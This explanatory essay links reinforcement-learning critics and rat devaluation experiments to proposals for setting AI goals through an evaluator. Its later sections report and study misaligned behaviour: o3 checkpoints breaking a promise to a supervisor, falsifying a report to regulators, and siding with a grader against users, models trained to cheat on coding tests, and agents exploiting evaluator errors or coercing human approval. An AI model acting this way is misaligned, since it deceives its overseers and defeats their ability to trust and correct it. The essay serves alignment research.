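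More recent methods deal with this by learning a family of policies in advance, one for each list of numbers z, along with each policy's successor features. In each state, policy z takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the guarantee that the resulting policy is best for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. If an engineer has only a set of scored states for a new reward, a linear regression of the scores on the features supplies the weights, as *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

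No choice of weights can express a reward that the features leave out. If the features cover only food and water, for example, no weights can direct the agent to an arm where a bell rings. *Forward-backward representations* address this by learning the features as well. They approximate how often the agent will visit each later state s′ by multiplying the outputs of two networks, F(s, a, z) · B(s′). According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), an engineer can then turn a new reward into a policy without giving the agent further experience, by averaging r(s)B(s) over a sample of states to get z.

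*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this method can in theory represent any reward. In practice, B has a fixed number of outputs, so it blurs some distinctions between states. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) proposes an extra step, after the new reward arrives, that searches the family for a better policy than the one the formula selects. Both the guarantee and the formula assume that the environment stays the same.

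### Rats and spoiled food

Experimenters can change how much a rat values an outcome, although they cannot replace its critic. In an **outcome devaluation** experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Next, the experimenters make the food unattractive, for example by giving the rat a drug that causes nausea after it eats. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it cannot learn from getting the devalued food after a press. The rat should press less from the start if it uses the food's current value, but keep pressing if it relies on a stored preference for pressing, like an actor whose critic has changed.

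After a food is devalued, rats sometimes press the lever for it less and sometimes keep pressing as often. *Investigating habits* describes early experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in which moderately trained rats pressed less. The training schedule also matters. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, the same mice learned to press in two settings. In one, every press had some chance of earning food, and in the other, a press earned food only after a varying amount of time had passed. After devaluation, the mice pressed less in the first setting but not in the second.

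Lesions separate the two kinds of control. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats on the time-based schedule and then made the reward, sucrose, unattractive. All the rats ate less of it, so the devaluation had worked. Rats without lesions and rats with lesions of the dorsomedial striatum pressed as before, and only the rats with dorsolateral lesions pressed less.

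| Training | Lesion | Pressing for the devalued food |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based schedule, rats | None | Continues |
| Time-based schedule, rats | Dorsomedial striatum | Continues |
| Time-based schedule, rats | Dorsolateral striatum | Falls |
| Chance-based schedule, mice | None | Falls |
| Chance-based schedule, mice | Premotor cortex | Continues |

We can learn little from the dorsomedial result in the table, because rats on this schedule ignored the devaluation even without a lesion. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites other work in which dorsomedial lesions eliminated the normal response to devaluation.

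These results fit a dorsolateral actor that stores preferences for actions and does not use the value of their outcomes. It cannot be the only actor, because rats without it still pressed the lever, and their pressing depended on the food's current value. The brain seems to have at least two routes from value to action, with a change in value affecting one immediately and the other only through further learning.

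Predicting which route will control a given animal's behavior is harder. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats as a group ignored devaluation after both short and long training, and individuals differed widely. Those rats do not fit a simple rule that practice turns deliberate actions into habits.

Responding to cues and pressing levers depend on different circuits. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that lesions of the lateral orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the effect of devaluation on responses to cues that predict food, but not its effect on actions that earn food. Dopamine can also reflect a drop in the food's value without new learning about the cue. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*,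 let rats eat until they were full and then presented a cue for food. The cue produced less dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than before, although the rats had not received the cue and the food together since becoming full.

A critic that stores only one learned number for the cue would not produce this drop. Its estimate would stay high until the rat ate the food after the cue and found it less rewarding.

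### A repulsive cue that became attractive

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested the reverse of devaluation, whether a change in the body could make something bad attractive. When one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea directly into the rat's mouth. The rats reacted to the water with disgust. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats did not have to press any of the levers.

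After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its liquid, the 12 rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected two drugs that made the rats' bodies respond as if they lacked sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed.

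The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. Until then, water that salty had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. When the experimenters later gave them the salt water, they reacted as if they liked it. Five days after the test, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats had lost much of their interest in the lever, although they had not tasted the salt water again in the meantime.

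Standard temporal-difference learning cannot explain the first approach to the salt lever. Suppose the critic has learned a value of −1 for the lever, and the salt water is now worth +1. The estimate would still be −1 until the animal tasted the water. With a step size of 0.5, it would then rise to 0 after one taste and 0.5 after two.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* keeps the learned value but lets the body's state rescale it when the animal meets the cue. In the version Robinson and Berridge use, the body's state adds log κ to the learned value, which is −1 for the salt lever. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the lever is still worth −1. If lack of sodium raises log κ to 2, the lever is worth +1. This equation alone doesn't explain why only the salt lever changed. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever also brings back a memory of the salty taste, which the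 brain re-evaluates.

Millidge and colleagues offer an explanation that works like exchanging the weights on successor features. In their model, the brain learns a separate value function for each type of reward and adds them up according to current need:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

The salt lever predicts one unit of salt throughout, but a lack of sodium changes the weight on salt from −1 to +1. This reverses the salt lever's value without changing the sugar lever's. Storing predictions of each type of reward for each place takes less memory than storing how often each place leads to every other place. A grid of 36 squares with three types of reward needs 3 × 36 = 108 numbers instead of 36 × 36 = 1,296.

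The model depends on the brain already keeping a separate value estimate for salt, which is plausible because the body needs salt. An animal could not switch in this way to an outcome it has no estimate for. There is little direct evidence for separate value functions. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that some responded more to pictures predicting juice and others to pictures predicting banana. They describe this as a preliminary test.

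The rats in the experiment also had not learned any action to get salt. Robinson and Berridge contrast this with earlier studies, in which rats that lacked sodium did not pursue such actions until they had tasted salt while in that state. Other rats did press more on a lever that had been paired with salt, perhaps because the lever was itself a cue that attracted them. A new bodily need can therefore change a rat's attraction to a cue at once, but it may not change an action that once earned the same outcome until the rat tastes that outcome again.

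## Proposals to set an AI's goals through its critic

When the rats' bodies lacked sodium, the salt lever became attractive before they had tasted anything new. Evidently, an evaluation used in each choice can change an animal's behavior at once. Several researchers want AI agents to work this way, consulting an evaluator whenever they decide what to do. People could then set an agent's goals by changing what its evaluator rates highly. These agents mostly do not exist yet, so the case for each proposal depends on assumptions about how they would learn and plan.

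### Human values as a critic's estimates

Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who has worked on computer models of the basal ganglia, argued in 2023 that human values are largely a critic's estimates of future reward. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain's dopamine system includes a critic, which learns to predict reward and uses its predictions to train behaviour.
2. This critic can evaluate any concept a person has learned. When people say that they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release.
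3. When people plan, they imagine possible outcomes, and the critic estimates how good each one is.
4. Habits form under the critic's training signals, so the critic also shapes behaviour that involves no planning.
5. An AI with a similar critic would therefore have its goals in one place, where engineers could read and edit them.

To make an edit, engineers would prompt the AI to think about something like human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic. Herd does not claim that this would solve the whole problem. Engineers would still have to decide what they want and find the concepts that represent it, and the AI's values might shift once it was beyond their control.

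The second premise goes furthest beyond the evidence. Herd cites brain scans in which money and social rewards produce similar activity, and experiments in which monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a drink of water, even when it cannot change how much they get. These findings extend the critic's role beyond food and drink, but not to abstract ideas such as freedom, for which Herd concedes there is no direct evidence. The first premise is also less secure than Herd suggests, because dopamine's error signals would look much the same in a learner with no separate critic. Herd places the critic mainly in the amygdala and related areas, while most experiments on the actor-critic model have looked for it in the ventral striatum.

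If thinking about freedom triggers a reward signal, a person could get the signal by daydreaming and never do anything. Herd replies that a critic can learn which cues mean no reward will follow, as animals do in conditioned inhibition. Someone who imagines a meal all afternoon is still hungry in the evening, and the critic can learn from that. One sceptic objected that this does not explain how the critic distinguishes imagination from reality, and that only a fixed link to basic needs would keep such a system stable. Herd accepts that real rewards must always outweigh imagined ones. An engineer who set the value of an abstract concept to the maximum would override that safeguard.

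Herd expects a powerful critic to make an AI more capable as well as easier to control. The critic could evaluate an intermediate step without the AI having to plan all the way to the final reward, as a chess program scores a position a few moves ahead. Developers would then have a reason to build a powerful critic even if they did not care about safety.

### Making a learned concept valuable

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on how to control a future AI that uses brain-like learning algorithms, published a more detailed plan in 2023. The plan assumes that one part of the agent produces thoughts, another assigns each thought a value, and the agent acts on the thoughts with high values. It also assumes that the value of a thought combines the values of its parts.

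Byrnes illustrates this with a person whose idol says that the moon is wonderful. If "moon" now has a value of 10 and "poster" has a value of 0, a thought that mixes the two equally is worth 5, so the person starts to want a poster of the moon. The thought of a villain blowing up the moon begins with the moon present and ends with it gone, so its value falls from 10 to 0. Byrnes suggests that this fall makes the thought unpleasant, much as a drop in predicted value produces a negative error in temporal-difference learning.

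The plan would do the same to an AI with the concept of human flourishing:

1. Train the agent until it has learned the concept, but stop before it can undermine its developers' plans.
2. Find the internal activity that represents the concept, for instance by recording the agent while it watches videos in which people use the words.
3. Check that this activity represents flourishing itself and not people talking about flourishing.
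4. Give the activity a very high value, and set other values to zero or let them fade.

Byrnes chose flourishing partly because an agent can observe it in other people. To find the activity that represents "I am being sincerely helpful", engineers would have to identify a moment when the agent was sincere, but pretence would look the same from outside.

An agent that valued only flourishing might neglect to charge its batteries. Byrnes replies that the thought "charge the batteries in order to help people flourish" contains the valued concept, so the agent could still find it attractive. But a real agent cannot trace every action to its final purpose, so it would also have to learn to value useful means for themselves, and it might later pursue them at the expense of flourishing. Byrnes hopes that the agent would always value the means less than the end.

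Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a similar fault in reward functions, which often express people's beliefs about how to reach their goals as well as the goals themselves. A critic mixes means and ends by design. For a rat that always turns east, the junction of the T-maze has a value of 0.9, although the rat gets no reward there. If an engineer mistook these values for goals and rewarded the rat at every step with the value of its location, waiting at the junction forever would bring a total reward of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 + …, which comes to 9. Entering the east arm and finishing the run would bring only 1, so a rat that maximized this reward would never reach the food.

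Byrnes presented the plan only as the least bad one available, and said he did not know whether it would lead to a good future.

### A fixed cost beside a trainable critic

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) sketches an agent made of separate modules, a design that does not require anyone to edit the critic. One module perceives the world, another predicts what will happen next, and a cost module scores the predicted situations. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) describes this score as "discomfort" and has the actor find the best sequence of actions.

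Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes immediate discomfort, for example when the agent suffers damage or breaks a built-in rule. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It is an ordinary critic with the sign reversed, since the agent tries to keep its estimates low.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a wet floor or go around it. The cost of a plan is the sum of the two parts.

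| Plan | Immediate intrinsic cost | Critic's prediction of later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the wet floor | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Go round | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A robot whose critic has learned to predict a high cost for crossing a wet floor will go around it. If an engineer set that prediction to 0, the robot would cross the floor on its next trip, but after a few falls the critic would learn the true cost again. Lasting control therefore comes from the intrinsic cost. The argument for the design has three premises: the agent chooses plans by their predicted cost, the critic's predictions derive from the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change the intrinsic cost. If all three hold, whoever writes the intrinsic cost sets the agent's long-run goal.

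Kindness is hard to measure, unlike damage and wasted energy. LeCun has presented the design as a route to AI that is controllable and even empathetic. Byrnes accepts that it might be, but only if someone solves the hard problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost. Because the intrinsic cost module is fixed, it also cannot correct its mistakes. If it measures kindness by smiling faces, the critic will learn to predict smiling faces, and more training will only make those predictions more accurate.

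In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes counts LeCun among the researchers working towards roughly brain-like AI who seem committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly, so others may also get to fill in that module.

### Goals that the critic does not hold

All three proposals assume that the evaluator governs what the agent does. One objection to Herd is that heroin would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people who have never taken it do not want it. On this view, the reluctance comes from the person's history and is stored in the actor, so someone who examined only the reward circuits would get that person's values wrong.

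Herd replies that people who consider heroin imagine withdrawal and a ruined life, and that their critic gives those outcomes a very low value. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the objection concerns the reward heroin would produce and Herd means the critic's learned estimate, which can be low even if the reward would be high. The reply therefore works for people who think about the consequences.

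Setting goals through the critic works less well for behaviour that does not involve planning. Herd says that the critic still controls such behaviour because it trained the actor, "minus generalization errors". Those errors are the main worry. The CoinRun agent's critic had trained its actor, but the actor still ran past the place that the critic rated highest. Habits raise a similar problem. Some rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer like, and editing the critic would leave such habits in place until further learning changed them.

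In his essay on reward, Alexander Turner argues more generally that training signals and trained goals differ in methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Suppose a robot has learned to seek rubbish because it was rewarded for binning it, and later discovers that a button produces reward directly. The robot will judge pressing the button by what it already cares about, and pressing it would not get any rubbish into the bin.

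Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not particularly favour those that seek reward, even if such agents should get the most. Selection equally favours agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, for example, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that it keeps trying every action. Turner points out that for people to meet this assumption, they would have to cross the world to take cocaine.

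If Turner is right, it makes little sense to treat the reward function as a statement of the agent's goals. The same applies to a critic that only supplies training signals, because engineers who edited it would change those signals but could only guess what the agent would learn from them.

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. The 2022 version assumed that an agent would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was. But language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now thinks it more likely that a model will pursue the reward signal for its own sake, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce such a model.

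### What a model believes about its grader

The best test so far is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 language model, all from one reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities. None had received safety training. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour.

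The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts rather than stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. One copy of the model learned from these documents that the grader rewards one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse.

The conflict between the two parties matters because, in early trials where the researchers changed only one party's preferences, models inferred that the others shared them. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

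If R is the share of answers that use a particular style, the researchers measure reward-seeking as

Δ = logit R(grader prefers the style, leadership opposes it) − logit R(leadership prefers the style, grader opposes it)

where logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm makes changes comparable between styles that the model uses rarely and styles that it uses nearly all the time.

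Averaged over 14 coding tests, Δ rose from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the parties in conflict. It changed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, so the rise can't be explained only by later checkpoints becoming more obedient to any authority in the documents. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

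The researchers then applied the same method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

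In the units of Δ, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any documents, so the documents hardly made it less honest. But the belief that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of another model, each trained to please a different party. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They also applied the method to two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, this training raised the gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in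 the other.

These results count against the strong form of Turner's 2022 argument, in which thoughts about reward play little part in what training reinforces. They fit his revised version and do not refute his remaining prediction. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The promise and style tests did not pose that choice, because the late checkpoint followed the grader in the promise test by finishing its task, and in the style tests it could finish the task in either style. Højmark and colleagues give one hand-picked example closer to Turner's definition, in which a user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one because a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

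The tests also cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A critic would not settle this, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers earn the same rewards, so a critic trained on either would learn the same values.

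### Plans that the evaluator overrates

Making the agent consult its evaluator would close the gap between critic and actor, but the agent could then exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Turner argues against designs in which an agent tries to find the plan with the highest grade. Suppose people want diamonds, and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. A planner that searches for the highest prediction will accept a plan that produces no diamonds if a mistake in the grader gives that plan the highest grade. Turner estimated a roughly 95% chance that developers will fail to train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent planner, and a roughly 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

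Turner compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard with a child who wants to work hard. The first has a reason to fool his mother. The second notices that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in his next class, so he walks away. He also compares plans and picks the one that seems best, but he does not look for plans that would make his own judgement as favourable as possible.

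The more plans an agent considers, the more often it will find one that its evaluator overrates. Suppose an evaluator wildly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that considers five plans per decision will find such a plan about once in 200,000 decisions, while an agent that considers a million will find one in 63% of its decisions and choose it each time.

Sceptics reply that the second child's values may also differ from what his mother intended, so Turner should compare the danger of a fooled evaluator with the danger of wrong values. They add that an agent sometimes has no one to imitate and cannot rely on trial and error, so it has to plan using a learned estimate of what is good. Both replies are fair, but an exhaustive search is still unsafe.

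LeCun's design is the most vulnerable of the three, because its actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. In Byrnes's plan, the agent evaluates thoughts as they occur to it, and it would use its current values to judge any plan to deceive itself. Someone who loves the moon, for example, would not want to learn to call a paper circle the moon.

One reader of the plan objected that people accept such substitutes all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil into their arms to look muscular. Other people avoid every argument and call the result harmony, and they resist correction because it would reduce harmony as they define it. An agent that protects its current values would also preserve any mistakes in them.

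### Learning after the edit

An edited value also has to survive further learning. If the agent's reward function doesn't reward flourishing, further updates will gradually erase the high value, just as they corrected the swapped critic's estimates. The engineers can prevent this by freezing the evaluator or by changing the reward function to support the edit.

Byrnes now regards this as a central difficulty. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes how, if learning continues, the agent's desires come to fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the agent may force people to approve.

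Freezing the values causes a different problem, because the agent keeps learning about the world and its concepts change. An agent with a frozen value for human flourishing might later have to decide whether the concept covers people who have greatly altered their bodies or minds. The original edit does not contain an answer, so the agent would decide in a way its designers did not choose.

By the end of 2025, Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* that the 2023 plan had severe issues that might have no solution. Byrnes was mainly concerned that the plan clashed with continuous learning, but was also uneasy about creating a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

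In the 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes is "much more pessimistic" about that approach than about designing a better reward function, and calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place to intervene. The new work starts from two human drives. One makes people feel good when their friends are happy, and the other makes them want their friends' approval and take pride in their own virtues. Of the two options after an edit, Byrnes leans towards letting the agent's values keep changing, as human values do, and relying on the agent to protect the values it considers important.

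This moves Byrnes closer to LeCun, since both now put the goal in the signal that trains the evaluator. It also raises Turner's question again of what an agent learns from such a signal. Byrnes worries, for instance, that people may be honest partly because they could get caught, and that a far more powerful agent with the same drives would not have that reason to be honest.

### What each proposal requires

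The proposals work only if the agent has a distinct evaluator, the evaluator takes part in choices, its evaluations last as the agent learns, and people can identify the concepts it uses.

| Requirement | Herd | Byrnes, 2023 plan | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct evaluator | A critic with its own adjustable connections | A part that assigns values, separate from the part that produces thoughts | A cost module with a fixed part and a critic |
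| Takes part in choices | Directly in planning, but only through training for habits | For every thought the agent might act on | For every plan the actor compares |
| Lasts as the agent learns | Edited connections must survive later updates | The value must survive, and the concept must keep its meaning | The intrinsic cost is fixed, but its inputs must keep their meaning |
| Identifiable concepts | Engineers must be able to evoke the right concept with a prompt | Engineers must find the activity for flourishing and tell it from similar concepts | Designers must express what they want in terms the module can compute |

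Current systems meet some of these requirements. A language model trained with PPO has a critic, often a separate network, but does not use it after training, and a model trained with GRPO never has one. Researchers have found directions inside language models that affect choices and correspond to recognisable concepts, but they have not found a distinct evaluator that works the same way in every context. Chess programs such as Lc0 use a separate value estimate before every move, and users can adjust it, although it covers only wins, draws and losses.

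Successor features probably come closest to meeting all four. The weights that define the goal are separate from everything the agent learns, they affect its next choice, further learning does not change them, and they apply to features that a designer has named. But the designer has to choose those features in advance. That is feasible for food and water in a maze, but for human flourishing, choosing them amounts to the problem that Byrnes hoped to avoid by using a concept the agent had learned for itself.
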